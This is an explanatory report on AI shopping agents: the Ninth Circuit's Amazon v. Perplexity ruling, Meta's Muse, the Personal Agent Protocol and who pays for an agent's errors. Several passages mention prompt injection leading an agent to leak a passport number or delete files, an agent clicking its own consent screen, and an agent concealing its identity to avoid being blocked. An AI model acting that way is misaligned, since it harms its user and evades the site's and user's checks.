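Several civil liberties groups supported Perplexity. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and others joined, supplied the technical account that the court quoted and called the clearest. It explained that only the browser, never Perplexity's servers, communicates directly with Amazon's server. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the ACLU were concerned about journalists and researchers who study platforms with automated tools, often through accounts that volunteers let them use. If a platform's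 refusal outweighed the volunteer's consent, Facebook or Amazon could use a hacking law to stop people from investigating it. This is a serious objection to Amazon's position, because the rule would restrict careful researchers as well as careless shopping agents.

The judges heard the case in June. According to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the case could be seen as a user giving Perplexity a key and Perplexity then going in. Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" Tung's analogy would have favoured Amazon because it treats Perplexity as the visitor, leaving only the question of whether a customer may lend out her key.

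### Why the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction

Still, the panel ruled for Perplexity. Judge Milan Smith began with the wording of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. "Whoever" means a person or a company, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it can't break this law itself.

A company can use a tool to break in, so the court next asked whether Perplexity had used the Assistant to enter Amazon's computers, in the sense *Van Buren* gives to "access". It held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not, by themselves, amount to entering. The customer enters, and the Assistant helps her do particular things there.

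Smith supported this with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law against liability. The rule applies here because the CFAA is mainly a criminal statute and its words must mean the same thing in civil suits. Amazon's reading would also have meant that Perplexity illegally accessed Amazon whenever a customer used the Assistant, so the customer might be criminally liable for helping it. The court doubted that Congress had wanted this.

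Amazon's claim under California's computer access law failed for the same reason. That law defines access more broadly, to include causing a computer to process data, but liability also depends on who gains or causes the access.

The court also rejected the rest of Amazon's case for an injunction. It found the harm from a worse shopping experience too abstract. The security evidence was thin because only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Smith added that an injunction would leave consumers with less choice and hold back "a nascent technology" without good reason.

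ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the court shifted the dispute from whether Perplexity had authorization to whose technology accesses the site, which let it avoid the authorization question that Chesney had answered. *Power Ventures* is still good law, and a site's refusal still outweighs a user's consent whenever the AI company itself accesses the site.

The opinion is least convincing on how the two cases differ. Smith writes that they differ "in several respects" but explains only one, which is that the earlier judges had assumed access without discussing it. He then concedes that their description implied Power had accessed Facebook's servers. The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* offers a clearer distinction: Power's own systems caused the messages to go out on Facebook, while everything Perplexity does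 passes through the user's machine. That distinction is workable, but it depends more on the route data takes than on who makes the decisions.

### Amazon asks for a rehearing

Amazon pressed this point on 18 August, when it asked for a new hearing before eleven of the circuit's judges. It argued that a user may say only "order paper towels", without naming a shop, and that Perplexity's software then selects Amazon, logs in with the user's stored details and clicks through her account. Amazon wrote that such a user never chose to visit the store, so she can't be the one who accessed it (MediaPost).

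This is Amazon's most persuasive argument. The court's account fits a customer who opens Amazon and asks the Assistant to compare two kettles, but it fits badly when the Assistant picks the shop and she learns which one she "entered" from the receipt. Perplexity could reply that she chose to run the software on her computer and store her login there, and that people often delegate a choice and remain responsible for it. An employer who sends an employee to buy paper towels has still bought them, whichever shop the employee chooses. But the CFAA concerns who accesses a computer, and the employer in this example never entered the shop.

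Amazon also argued that the panel had applied the wrong standard in reviewing Chesney's decision, and that its ruling should not be left to dominate an area with so little case law (Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026)). The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, backed the request. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports the group's view that the ruling creates "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for its actions, and that the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant. The Ninth Circuit denied the request on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

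### Local agents and cloud agents

The ruling is narrow. It concerns a preliminary injunction, so the judges assessed only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far. It covers the CFAA and its Californian counterpart, and other federal appeals courts are free to disagree. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," Smith wrote. The court expressly left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that means Perplexity itself enters Amazon's servers.

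One such fact could be where the browser runs. With a cloud agent, the AI company's own machines contact the site. Cooley warns that agents which don't use the customer's computer as a relay carry more risk, and Ropes & Gray advise developers that the design of a product now matters to its legal position. The flight change shows how much can depend on it:

| Situation | Whose computer contacts the airline | The AI company's position under the CFAA |
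|---|---|---|
| A local agent changes the flight in the traveller's own browser, though the airline has refused agents | Hers | Probably safe, on facts like Comet's |
| A cloud agent reads public fares | The company's | Probably safe under *hiQ* |
| A cloud agent logs in to her booking, and the airline has not objected | The company's | Unclear, but her consent may be enough for now |
| A cloud agent logs in to her booking after the airline has told the company to stop | The company's | At risk under *Power Ventures* |
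| A local agent chooses the airline itself and buys a ticket while she sleeps | Hers | Unclear, because she directs so little of it |

The first two rows follow decided cases, and the others are predictions. Even the fourth is uncertain, because a court could treat the traveller as the visitor although she is only using a browser on somebody else's server. Copyright law has a precedent for this in *Cablevision*, where a company kept its customers' television recordings on its own equipment and the court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, raises the comparison in comments added to McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*.

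Goldman also recalls a 2007 case that points the other way, in which Ticketmaster won against RMG. As he understands it, RMG supplied ticket brokers with software for quickly buying scarce tickets. The brokers ran the software, but RMG relayed their requests through many network addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. An AI company that routes a cloud agent's traffic through changing addresses looks more like RMG than like a browser maker.

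The last row depends on which of two facts mattered more to the Ninth Circuit. The court stressed that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's and that the Assistant relies on direction from the user. Both facts favoured Perplexity in Comet's case, so the judges didn't have to rank them. If the route of the data is decisive, a local agent that acts overnight is as legally safe as one that the traveller watches. If the user's direction is decisive, the company's protection weakens as agents do more on their own. A company could also combine the local and cloud designs, for example by copying the traveller's login cookie from her laptop to its own servers and continuing the task there. Its servers would then contact the airline directly, which would make the product closer to a cloud agent.

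The distinction is awkward for site owners because cloud agents are easier to recognise than local ones, yet the companies behind them now face the greater risk under the CFAA. Amazon's central complaint was that Comet hid its identity, but the court did not rely on this in its finding on access. An AI company that wants to avoid a lawsuit therefore has a reason to move its agent onto the customer's computer, where it is harder for the airline to block and the CFAA is harder to apply.

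### Contracts, and the risk to users

The court left site owners another way to enforce their rules. In a footnote, Smith wrote that the outcome does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service for users. Ropes & Gray says a site might still sue for breach of contract, unfair competition or trespass to chattels, which here means interfering with someone's servers.

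A contract normally binds only those who have accepted it. The traveller accepted the airline's terms when she opened her account, but the company that made her agent may never have accepted them. The simplest contract claim is therefore against her. Goldman asks whether Amazon could sue Perplexity's users for breach of contract, or even under the CFAA, if Perplexity is "off the hook" after the ruling.

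A CFAA claim against a customer looks weak. She has a valid account, *Van Buren* protects people who misuse access they are entitled to, and the Ninth Circuit has repeatedly warned against turning everyday conduct into a federal crime. The claim would be stronger if the airline closed her account and she sent an agent back in, because she would then have no permission of her own.

A contract claim is easier to establish, although few shops would want to sue a customer over a small purchase. They are more likely to suspend her account, which they can do without going to court, and she could lose a stored balance or a booking. So the ruling treats her as the visitor in law but gives her little control over how the visit looks to the site. She can't change the name that Comet sends to Amazon, and she may not know that Amazon's terms require one. The court did not decide who pays when an agent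 orders the wrong thing.

Independent lawyers disagree more about what should follow than about the result. McCarthy, who had called Chesney's order "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agents, thinks the Ninth Circuit replaced a bad precedent with a better one, but adds that Perplexity may still face legal trouble. EFF welcomed the decision because large companies too often use the CFAA to bully smaller ones that make helpful tools, and even developers who only build such tools worry about the law.

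Goldman is more doubtful. He thinks courts will now have to look closely at how each AI company helps its users, and that past some "undefined and currently invisible line" the company will count as the one acting. He expects inconsistent judgments and high legal costs. He also sees no easy policy answer. If every site can exclude agents by contract, people may have to check each service's terms before using an ordinary tool. But Amazon had stated its wishes clearly, and site owners need to be able to turn away hostile visitors, even if they tend to claim more power than they need.

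His worry about contracts is well founded, because terms of service bring back the problem the court avoided under the CFAA. A site owner can use them to forbid an agent for any reason, including to protect its advertising, and the customer who must follow them has probably not read them. They do have the advantage that breaking them is not a crime.

### Back in the district court

The Ninth Circuit returned the case to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September 2026. Amazon had begun blocking Meta's shopping agent, Muse, the day before. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers.

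This is so far only an accusation, but it could reopen the CFAA claim. The Ninth Circuit ruled "on the record before us", and the most important fact in that record was that Perplexity's servers do not communicate with Amazon's. If Amazon proved that they do, Comet would look much more like a cloud agent, and *Power Ventures* would again be the closest precedent. If it can't, the contract claims will matter more, and the dispute will depend on what Amazon's terms say and whether Perplexity agreed to them.

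## September to December 2026: Amazon blocks Muse and a sign-in protocol spreads

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity concerned an agent in the customer's own browser. Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse runs in Meta's cloud instead, on a dedicated virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September. On 6 October, Meta and Sierra, which sells customer-service agents to businesses, announced a sign-in protocol that lets a site allow an agent to take some actions but not others.

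### Muse, Amazon and Shopify

Users talk to Muse in a chat thread, and Meta designed it to take more initiative and work for longer than a typical chatbot. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp US only* reports that Muse opens its own web browser, pays with a card generated for each transaction, and stops to ask before it sends an email or spends money. If the traveller asked Muse to move her flight, it should ask before paying the change fee, as ChatGPT does. The single-use card presumably limits the harm if someone later steals its number, but not if Muse picks the wrong flight.

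These safeguards protect the customer, but Amazon also has a commercial reason to block agents. An agent that goes straight to one kettle and pays for it skips most of the advertising on Amazon's pages. In Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025), Scot Wingo, whose company helps brands sell through AI agents, said of Amazon's earlier measures against ChatGPT that Amazon wants to be "the front door" of the internet, not its back end. He guessed that it would fight over this "for quite a while". Amazon's complaints about hidden agents may still be valid, but its commercial motive suggests that better confirmation prompts in Muse would not be enough to end the block. Meta's legal position is also probably weaker than Perplexity's, because the Ninth Circuit's August ruling relied on the fact that the customer's own computer contacted Amazon.

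Amazon also sends software to shop on other sellers' sites. Around Christmas 2025, Sarah Burzio, who runs a stationery business and doesn't sell on Amazon, noticed a flurry of orders from email addresses ending in "buyforme.amazon". Bloomberg Government's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) reports that Amazon had copied her product listings and was buying from her on behalf of its customers. Burzio didn't mind the extra sales until people began to complain. Amazon had not obtained her permission, although it expects agents to get its permission before they shop in its store. The email addresses did show who was buying, whereas Comet did not identify itself in Amazon's store.

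Unlike Amazon, Shopify signed a deal to make eligible stores "fully shoppable" through Muse, according to Insider Monkey's *Shopify Opens Its Doors to Muse, Here’s Why Amazon Won’t*. Shopify runs the software behind other businesses' online shops and earns money from their subscriptions and from fees on their sales, so a sale through Muse suits it about as well as one on the shop's own page. The merchants had less say, since a single default setting shared eligible stores' products with Meta on launch day, as Manic (2026) reports in *Shopify Now Enrolls Your Store In Every New AI Shopping Channel*.

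A shop owner might have good reasons to object to purchases by agents. Someone who sells a cheap printer hoping to sell ink too may lose the second sale when an agent buys only what its user named. But many owners never change a default setting, just as many of the artists on Squarespace never changed theirs for AI crawlers. The platform therefore often decides for small shops.

### A middle course between blocking and full access

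At present, a site either blocks an agent or lets it sign in as the user and do whatever she can. The Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy", is meant to give sites options between these two. The project's website, Personal Agent Protocol, gives the example of a hotel. Any agent may search for rooms, an agent whose user has signed in may see her reservations, and an agent needs her approval to book a room. PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a Korean account of the first full version, applies the same idea to an airline and adds that a traveller could let her agent see her itinerary but not change it.

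Sierra and Meta published a first draft on 9 October and announced version 1.0 on 13 November. Lane (2026), in *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms*, counts four drafts in a month. That is very fast for software that will handle access to people's bank accounts, although the partners tested the drafts on real websites and agents for about five weeks.

The launch partners included Shopify, Walmart, the payments company Stripe, and two makers of call-centre software, Genesys and NiCE. Several of the backers have a commercial interest in the protocol, which lets agents that visit sites communicate with agents that answer on the sites' behalf. Meta makes the first kind and Sierra sells the second. These backers have a strong reason to make the protocol work, and also a reason to favour conversations between agents over plain web pages.

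### A flight change under the protocol

Suppose the airline has adopted the protocol and the traveller again wants to move her flight to Saturday. Her agent first fetches /.well-known/poppy.json from the airline's website. This file identifies the airline, lists the scopes (named permissions) an agent can request, and describes how to reach the airline's APIs (programming interfaces) and the airline's own agent, if it has one.

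In the first draft's example, the agent also fetches a document from the airline's sign-in server. It then checks that the airline's file names the server and that the server's document lists the airline's domain. A fraudulent site could name the airline's sign-in server in its own file, but it couldn't add itself to the server's list. It could still set up its own sign-in server, so a successful check shows only that the site and the login page belong together.

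The agent can then open a guest session, which needs no login, and search for Saturday flights or ask about fees. It receives a short-lived token, a piece of signed data that it attaches to each request. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes a toolkit for the first draft in which the agent must also prove with each request that it holds a matching key, so that a copied token is useless without the key.

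The traveller has to sign in to open the booking. The standard method is OAuth, the system behind "Sign in with Google" buttons. She enters her password on the airline's own page and chooses which permissions, called scopes, to grant the agent, so the agent never needs her password. If the airline permits it, the agent can instead sign in for her with her email address and password.

That second route is convenient but riskier, because an agent with her password might also approve the consent screen, as the agent in *The Agent Clicks Approve* did. The protocol lets the airline set which scopes each kind of sign-in can provide, so it could limit password sign-ins to reading and require the traveller to visit its page herself before an agent may change anything.

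Once the traveller has signed in, the same session covers the airline's APIs, conversations with the airline's agent, and its ordinary web pages. Covering the pages matters because many sites offer some functions only there. Her own agent's browser proves which session it belongs to, and the airline sets its own cookie in that browser and applies the traveller's permissions on every page. When her agent clicks "Change flight", the airline can now tell that the agent made the click and apply her permissions to it.

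The agent's access lasts until the traveller or the airline revokes it. If she forgets to, a permission she gave for one flight change in October could still be valid for another in December. AgentManifest avoids this with single-use consent. Under the Personal Agent Protocol, she would have to withdraw the permission herself or narrow it with Charles's toolkit. Revoking it stops the agent's next request but doesn't recover a fee the agent has already paid.

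### Scopes and scope hints

The first draft let users choose only between read-only and write access. poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent guide to the protocol, listed finer permissions among the features still to come. In version 1.0, a site defines its own permissions, called scopes, describes each in plain words and can attach "scope hints" about its risks. PyTorchKR reproduces an example from the specification in which a shop marks permission to see orders as involving personal data but changing nothing, and permission to exchange or return items as "irreversible".

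The permissions part of the airline's file could follow the same pattern:

```json
{
  "protocol_version": "1.0",
  "organization": {
    "name": "Example Air",
    "domain": "airline.example"
  },
  "auth": {
    "scopes": {
      "bookings:read": "See your bookings and passenger details",
      "bookings:change": "Move a booking and pay the change fee",
      "bookings:cancel": "Cancel a booking",
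      "poppy:browser-sign-in": "Use our website while signed in"
    },
    "scope_hints": {
      "bookings:read": { "changes": "none", "personal_data": true },
      "bookings:change": { "changes": "irreversible", "personal_data": true },
      "bookings:cancel": { "changes": "irreversible", "personal_data": true }
    }
  }
}
```

Because the hints record two risks separately, the airline can mark opening a booking as a step that reveals private information without changing anything, which AgentManifest's four levels couldn't express. Neither hint covers the airline's own reasons for calling a step sensitive, such as the load on its servers, but the airline can act on those reasons by not offering a scope for that step.

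The airline's server can enforce a scope. If the traveller grants other scopes but withholds `bookings:cancel`, the server can refuse a cancellation regardless of the model's output or any hidden text in its input. A hint is only a label in a public file. Once she has granted `bookings:change`, the server will accept a payment from the agent, and it can't detect whether the word "irreversible" led the agent to ask her first.

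| Step | Scope | What the airline's server can enforce | What depends on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for Saturday flights | None needed | Limits on how often it answers | Choosing a suitable flight |
| Open the booking | `bookings:read`, granted | No access without the scope | Keeping the passport number private |
| Pay the change fee | `bookings:change`, granted | No payment without the scope | Asking her before it pays |
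| Cancel the booking by mistake | `bookings:cancel`, withheld | Refusal | Nothing |

With agent-permissions.json, only the agent's own software could stop a forbidden cancellation. Under the new protocol, the airline's server refuses it. The server checks the agent's request instead of the button it clicks, and ceLLMate also checks requests.

#### Personal data after the agent has read it

The `personal_data` hint depends most on the agent's good behaviour. The airline can withhold the passport number from an agent that lacks the right scope. But once an agent has read the number, the airline can't control where the agent sends it, and a prompt injection on another site could make the agent type it into a form there.

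Only the agent's maker can prevent that. Once an agent has opened anything the hint marks as personal, its software could stop it from sending data to unrelated sites without the traveller's approval. Google's limits on which sites Gemini may use serve a similar purpose, but Google has to work out which pages hold private information. A label from the site that holds the data could make that judgement more accurate.

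#### One label for a whole scope

A hint applies to every action its scope permits. In the specification's example, the permission to change orders covers exchanges, returns and changes to bookings, some of which are much harder to undo than others. An agent that prompts for every use of an "irreversible" scope will interrupt its user for minor changes, while one that never prompts makes no use of the label.

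The airline could define separate scopes for changing a seat and changing a flight. The hints would then be more precise, but the traveller would see a longer list when she signs in. The `bookings:change` scope above permits an $80 fee as well as a $45 one, so if she wanted a $60 limit, her agent or a tool such as ceLLMate would still have to enforce it.

As with AgentManifest, a site may understate the risk of its own checkout, so an AI company should let a site's hint add a confirmation prompt but never remove one. Muse would then stop before spending money, as Meta's own rule requires, even if a dishonest shop labelled its checkout as changing nothing.

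### Approval of a single action

Scopes define in advance what an agent may do, but the traveller may want to approve a specific change at a specific price. Charles's toolkit supports an extension for this, called Operations. The company proposes the action as a numbered version, the user approves that exact version, and the agent then confirms it. For example, the airline might propose moving her to the 9.40 flight on Saturday for $45. If the fee then rose to $80, that would be a new version, and her approval of the $45 version wouldn't cover it.

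This has an advantage over a prompt written by the agent, which may have misread the page. The airline knows that the change would cancel her return flight and can say so in the proposal.

The airline still needs proof that a person gave the approval. Signed approvals would presumably provide it, but PyTorchKR lists them as planned features, along with push notifications and payments tied to an approval. Until they are available, an airline that wants to be certain has to ask the traveller directly, for example by having her make the final click on its own page.

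The bank Mercury lets customers use a personal agent to check balances, sort spending and request transfers. Mercury says it sends money only after a request has passed the approval policy on the customer's account. If a firm's policy requires a director to approve large payments, an agent's request should wait for that approval, as an employee's would. Because the bank relies on its own rule, it doesn't need to trust what the agent reports.

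### Agents that stay outside the protocol

A server can apply these permissions only to agents that identify themselves. A local agent can ignore the airline's file and keep working in the traveller's own browser, and signing in through the protocol would only limit what it can do. Since the Ninth Circuit's ruling, the agent's maker also faces less legal risk in not using the protocol.

Cloud agents have more to gain from the protocol because sites can block them more easily. It offers them a direct connection to a site's APIs and a way to log in without the user giving them her password. Marro and colleagues hoped for a similar bargain with permission files, but with the protocol the site doesn't have to trust the agent to comply, because its own server enforces the limits.

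To apply those limits, the airline has to assign every page and API request that matters to the correct scope. If its developers overlook an old page for changing seats, an agent with read-only access might be able to use it. The task resembles writing a sitemap for ceLLMate, but the airline has a stronger reason to do it well because it is opening its own customers' accounts to outside software.

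### Adoption by late November

According to a summary of the 1.0 release on *Bret Taylor*, Sierra's page about its co-founder, the protocol is on for all Muse users, enabled for every Shopify merchant and live with several partners. PyTorchKR adds that Muse looks for the protocol's file first on every site it visits, and that Shopify publishes the file automatically, so merchants have nothing to build.

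On 17 November, four days after the announcement, PyTorchKR checked the files on three Shopify stores and Mercury, and all four were still version 0.4. The specification treats 0.4 and 1.0 as incompatible, so an agent built only for 1.0 couldn't use them. Four sites are a tiny sample, and Shopify may have updated its stores since. But a count of shops that publish a file would overstate how many can work with a 1.0 agent, and it wouldn't show how many purchases agents make through the protocol.

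Sierra named three partners as live users, though they were at different stages. Mercury had the most complete service. Turkish Airlines let agents look up fares and flight status, and retrieve a booking using its reference number and the passenger's surname. Members of its loyalty scheme could have an agent look for a business-class upgrade, which they approved before payment, but the airline was still working on letting them complete a purchase inside the conversation. The lender Synchrony was only exploring how agents might consider its financing when looking for products.

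The Turkish Airlines example also shows a limit of sign-in permissions. An ordinary confirmation email contains the booking reference and surname. If the airline requires nothing else, an agent with access to the traveller's mailbox can open her booking without asking her to grant any scope. Airlines allowed this kind of lookup long before agents existed, and a `bookings:read` scope adds little protection while they still allow it.

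More than 100 companies had joined as design partners by mid-November. OpenAI, whose board includes Taylor, has been one since 9 October. This is a weaker commitment than Meta's, because it doesn't mean that ChatGPT looks for the file or obeys it. On 11 October poppy.md found that the partner announcements didn't name Anthropic, Google or Amazon. Of the three, Amazon's absence matters most to shoppers, because Muse users can't use the protocol to enter a store that hasn't adopted it.

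The protocol also has rivals. Dina (2026), in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*, points out that Stripe and Shopify were already taking part in one run by Visa. poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026) explains that Visa's protocol, like a signed agent identity, proves who the agent is on each request, while Sierra and Meta's covers what the customer has allowed the agent to do, so a site could use both. PACT, a closer competitor from Decagon and Instinct, appeared on the same day as Sierra and Meta's protocol and also deals with consent. Instinct backs both PACT and Sierra and Meta's protocol, which suggests that the companies involved don't yet know which will last.

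### Who draws up the choices

The airline writes the list of scopes that the traveller chooses from. It could combine seeing a booking with receiving marketing offers, or put changing and cancelling under one permission, and she would have to accept the bundle or do without her agent. The airline also decides whether agents work through its web pages, an API or its own agent. A shop that doesn't want agents to compare prices could offer them only a conversation with a sales agent, which would answer questions about one product at a time.

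Version 1.0 also gives sites more ways to guide visiting agents. An airline might warn them that a change cancels the return flight, or ask them to mention its seat upgrades and hotel offers. A user who visits a web page herself can see what the site is promoting. Her agent may resist a sales pitch better than she would, but if it gives her only a recommendation, she may not learn that the site's guidance influenced it. The agent's maker could reduce this problem by having the agent tell her about the guidance.

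In *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* (2026), Mark Neely, a technology adviser in Sydney, worries more about the companies between the shop and the customer. He argues that the money from an open standard tends to go to whoever runs discovery, sets the default permissions and can see the sessions. Since most customers will accept the recommended settings, "the default effectively becomes the standard." He also warns that a company that sees sessions at many businesses learns patterns of demand that no single business can see, and could use them to target advertising or charge people different prices.

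Neely's warning fits Meta well. Charles's toolkit gives each site a different identifier for the same user, so an airline and a hotel can't easily match their records of her. But Meta runs the agent that visits both, and it earns most of its income from advertising. The protocol can limit what Muse does in her airline account without limiting what Meta learns from the visit. Neely wrote in October, before version 1.0, and he was making a prediction. He gives no evidence that Meta or anyone else has used sessions this way. His point about defaults has more support, because Shopify had already opened eligible stores to Muse through a setting that was on by default.

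## Who answers for an agent's wrong action

Suppose the traveller asks her agent to move her Friday flight to Saturday, but the agent picks Sunday and pays the airline's non-refundable $45 change fee. She would have paid that fee for the right change too, so her loss is the second fee to move from Sunday to Saturday, plus any rise in the fare.

The agent may have acted without approval for any of four reasons. The AI company's rules may not have required approval, or the traveller may have switched approval off. The agent may have ignored a request for approval in the airline's permission file, or the airline may have labelled the step as safe. Under the law in early December 2026, the traveller probably bears most of the loss in the first three cases and some of it in the fourth. The airline can usually keep the fee, her bank doesn't have to refund it, and the AI company owes her little.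 It would seem fair for whoever wrote the faulty rule to bear the loss.

### The contract with the airline

The basic US rule comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under the version printed in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". So the traveller can't cancel the change by showing that she never saw the page.

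Under the Act's official comments, such a program is a tool of the person who uses it, and that person is generally responsible for the results. The drafters had simple ordering software in mind, but they foresaw programs that might learn and act autonomously, and they left courts free to adapt the definition. A court could therefore, in principle, treat an AI agent differently.

The Act also lets a person cancel a transaction if she makes an error while dealing with a company's automated system and the system gives her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must notify the company promptly, return what she received and not have benefited from it. The company can't remove this right by contract. But the right covers only errors that a human being makes. If her own software picks the wrong day, the ordinary law of mistake applies. It usually releases her only if the airline caused the mistake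 or had reason to know of it, or if holding her to the deal would be unconscionable. A request for one seat on Sunday looks normal, so the airline would have little reason to suspect a mistake. She would have a much better case if the software had requested a thousand seats.

Cancellation rights help with other purchases. *Custobots and consumer law*, by the law firm Linklaters, lists them among the consumer rights at stake when agents deal with customers. In the EU and the UK, customers can return most goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason, so they can send back an unwanted kettle even if an agent chose it. The rule doesn't cover passenger transport, so the traveller can't use it to cancel her flight.

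### Disputing the payment

If the agent paid by debit card or bank transfer, the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act applies. The National Law Review's *Fraud Exception to Unauthorized Electronic Transfers Under the Electronic Funds Transfer Act* quotes the Act's definition of an unauthorised transfer, which is one that someone other than the customer starts without actual authority and that gives the customer no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the customer gave their card, code or other means of access, until the customer tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised.

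The $45 fee fails this test however one describes the agent. If the agent is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held under the CFAA, the traveller started the payment herself. If the AI company started it, she had given the company access. She also received a seat on Sunday, which a bank could call a benefit. Because of the exception for people she has given access, the bank may also refuse to refund later payments if she disconnects an agent in the AI company's app but doesn't tell the bank.

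Theft through prompt injection is a harder case. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the Act, takes the view in its *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* that a customer whom a fraudster tricks into sharing her login has not "furnished" it, so she keeps her protection. But the traveller gave her login to her agent willingly, and the thief tricked the agent. Her bank could argue that a payment her agent makes is her own, as it would be if a fraudster had persuaded her to send the money herself. She could answer that the thief started the payment and that she never gave the thief anything. Her argument fits the rule's purpose better, but this is an inference from guidance written for people, not agents.

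Even if she wins that argument, she might recover nothing when the sum is small. The text published by GovInfo caps a customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer at $50 or the amount taken before she reported it, whichever is less. On a $45 fee, a bank that relied on the cap could leave her with the whole loss.

Credit cards come under a different law, the Truth in Lending Act, with a similar result. A charge is unauthorised only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and an agent that she supplied with her card has at least apparent authority. She can dispute services that a merchant failed to deliver as agreed, but the airline delivered the flight that the agent ordered. The "zero liability" promises of Visa and Mastercard cover unauthorised charges, so they don't help her either. When an agent simply makes a mistake, the rules are fairly clear and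 go against the customer. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the legal protections "murky", and they are when an agent has been hijacked.

A better record of her instructions would help only partly. The IMF discusses payment mandates, in which a customer sets out in advance what an agent may buy. A mandate for a Saturday flight would prove that the Sunday payment went beyond what she had allowed. Under the US rules, the bank could still reply that she had given the agent access.

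### What the AI company's terms allow

That leaves the company that made the agent. Anthropic tells users of Claude in Chrome that they remain responsible for what it does in their browser. OpenAI's US terms of December 2024 supplied its services "as is", capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 or the past year's fees, and sent most disputes to individual arbitration. The cap would not have stopped the traveller from recovering $45, but the "as is" clause is a bigger obstacle because it removes any implied promise that the agent will pick the right day.

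In the US, a company can disclaim much of its responsibility for an agent's mistakes. California doesn't let a business contract out of responsibility for its own fraud, wilful injury or violations of law, but a mistake such as a wrong date isn't any of these. US courts also generally refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses between parties to a contract. The user has a better claim if the company broke a specific promise, such as that its agent always asks before paying. That could be a breach of contract or a deceptive practice under state consumer law, despite the disclaimer.

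European consumers have more protection. Under the EU's 2019 rules on digital content and services, a service provided in exchange for money or personal data must be fit for its normal purpose, and a company can't remove that right in its terms. If the service falls short, the customer can demand a repair, a price reduction or an end to the contract. National law determines whether the customer can get damages. In the UK, a business can't exclude its duty to perform a service with reasonable care and skill. Neither rule makes every error a breach. An agent that books the wrong day once in a thousand attempts may still meet the standard, and nobody has yet established what error rate a customer must accept.

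#### California's ban on blaming the AI

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. This rule, in *Civil Code section 1714.46* as published by Public.Law, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Baker Botts calls it "narrow but targeted".

The new section creates no new claim, so the traveller still needs a contract, a statute or a duty of care to sue on. Under the subdivision quoted in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, the company can still dispute causation and foreseeability and point to other people's fault. That includes the fault of a user who switched off approval. The law also covers people who "used" the AI, so if the traveller's agent damaged someone else's property, she could not argue in court that the agent had acted on its own.

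#### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which applies in the EU from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It counts software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It therefore treats local and cloud agents alike, whereas under the CFAA the difference between them may be decisive.

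The directive covers only certain kinds of loss, however, and a change fee isn't one of them:

| What a defective agent does | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Pays a fee for the wrong date | No, because this is a purely economic loss |
| Sets a medicine reminder for the wrong day, and the user falls ill | Yes, if the defect caused the illness |
| Permanently deletes family photos | Yes, unless she can restore them at no cost |
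| Deletes files that she also uses for work | No |
| Sends her passport number to a stranger | No, but data protection law may apply |

Where the directive applies, a manufacturer can't limit its liability by contract, so terms that make the user responsible have no effect on these losses. Nor can it reduce its liability because a third party exploited a security weakness in a defective product, for example by hiding text on a page that makes an agent delete the photos. The manufacturer could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. But AI companies have published warnings about prompt injection for years, so the weakness was discoverable even though nobody knows how to eliminate it.

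The company could still argue that the agent wasn't defective. An agent is defective if it doesn't offer the safety that a person is entitled to expect, given its design, instructions and foreseeable use. Courts have not yet applied this test to a web agent.

According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December. An agent released in 2025 may therefore stay under the old rules until its maker changes it substantially. That exemption may not last long, since AI companies replace the model inside an agent several times a year, but whether an update amounts to a new product is open to interpretation.

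### The loss in each of the four cases

| Why nobody caught the mistake | Who probably bears the loss | How settled this is |
|---|---|---|
| The company's rules required no approval | The traveller, unless the company had promised a prompt or European consumer law gives her damages | Her duty to pay the airline is settled; her claim against the company is not |
| She switched approval off | The traveller | Close to settled in the US |
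| The agent ignored the airline's request for approval | The traveller at first, with a somewhat better claim against the company | Inference |
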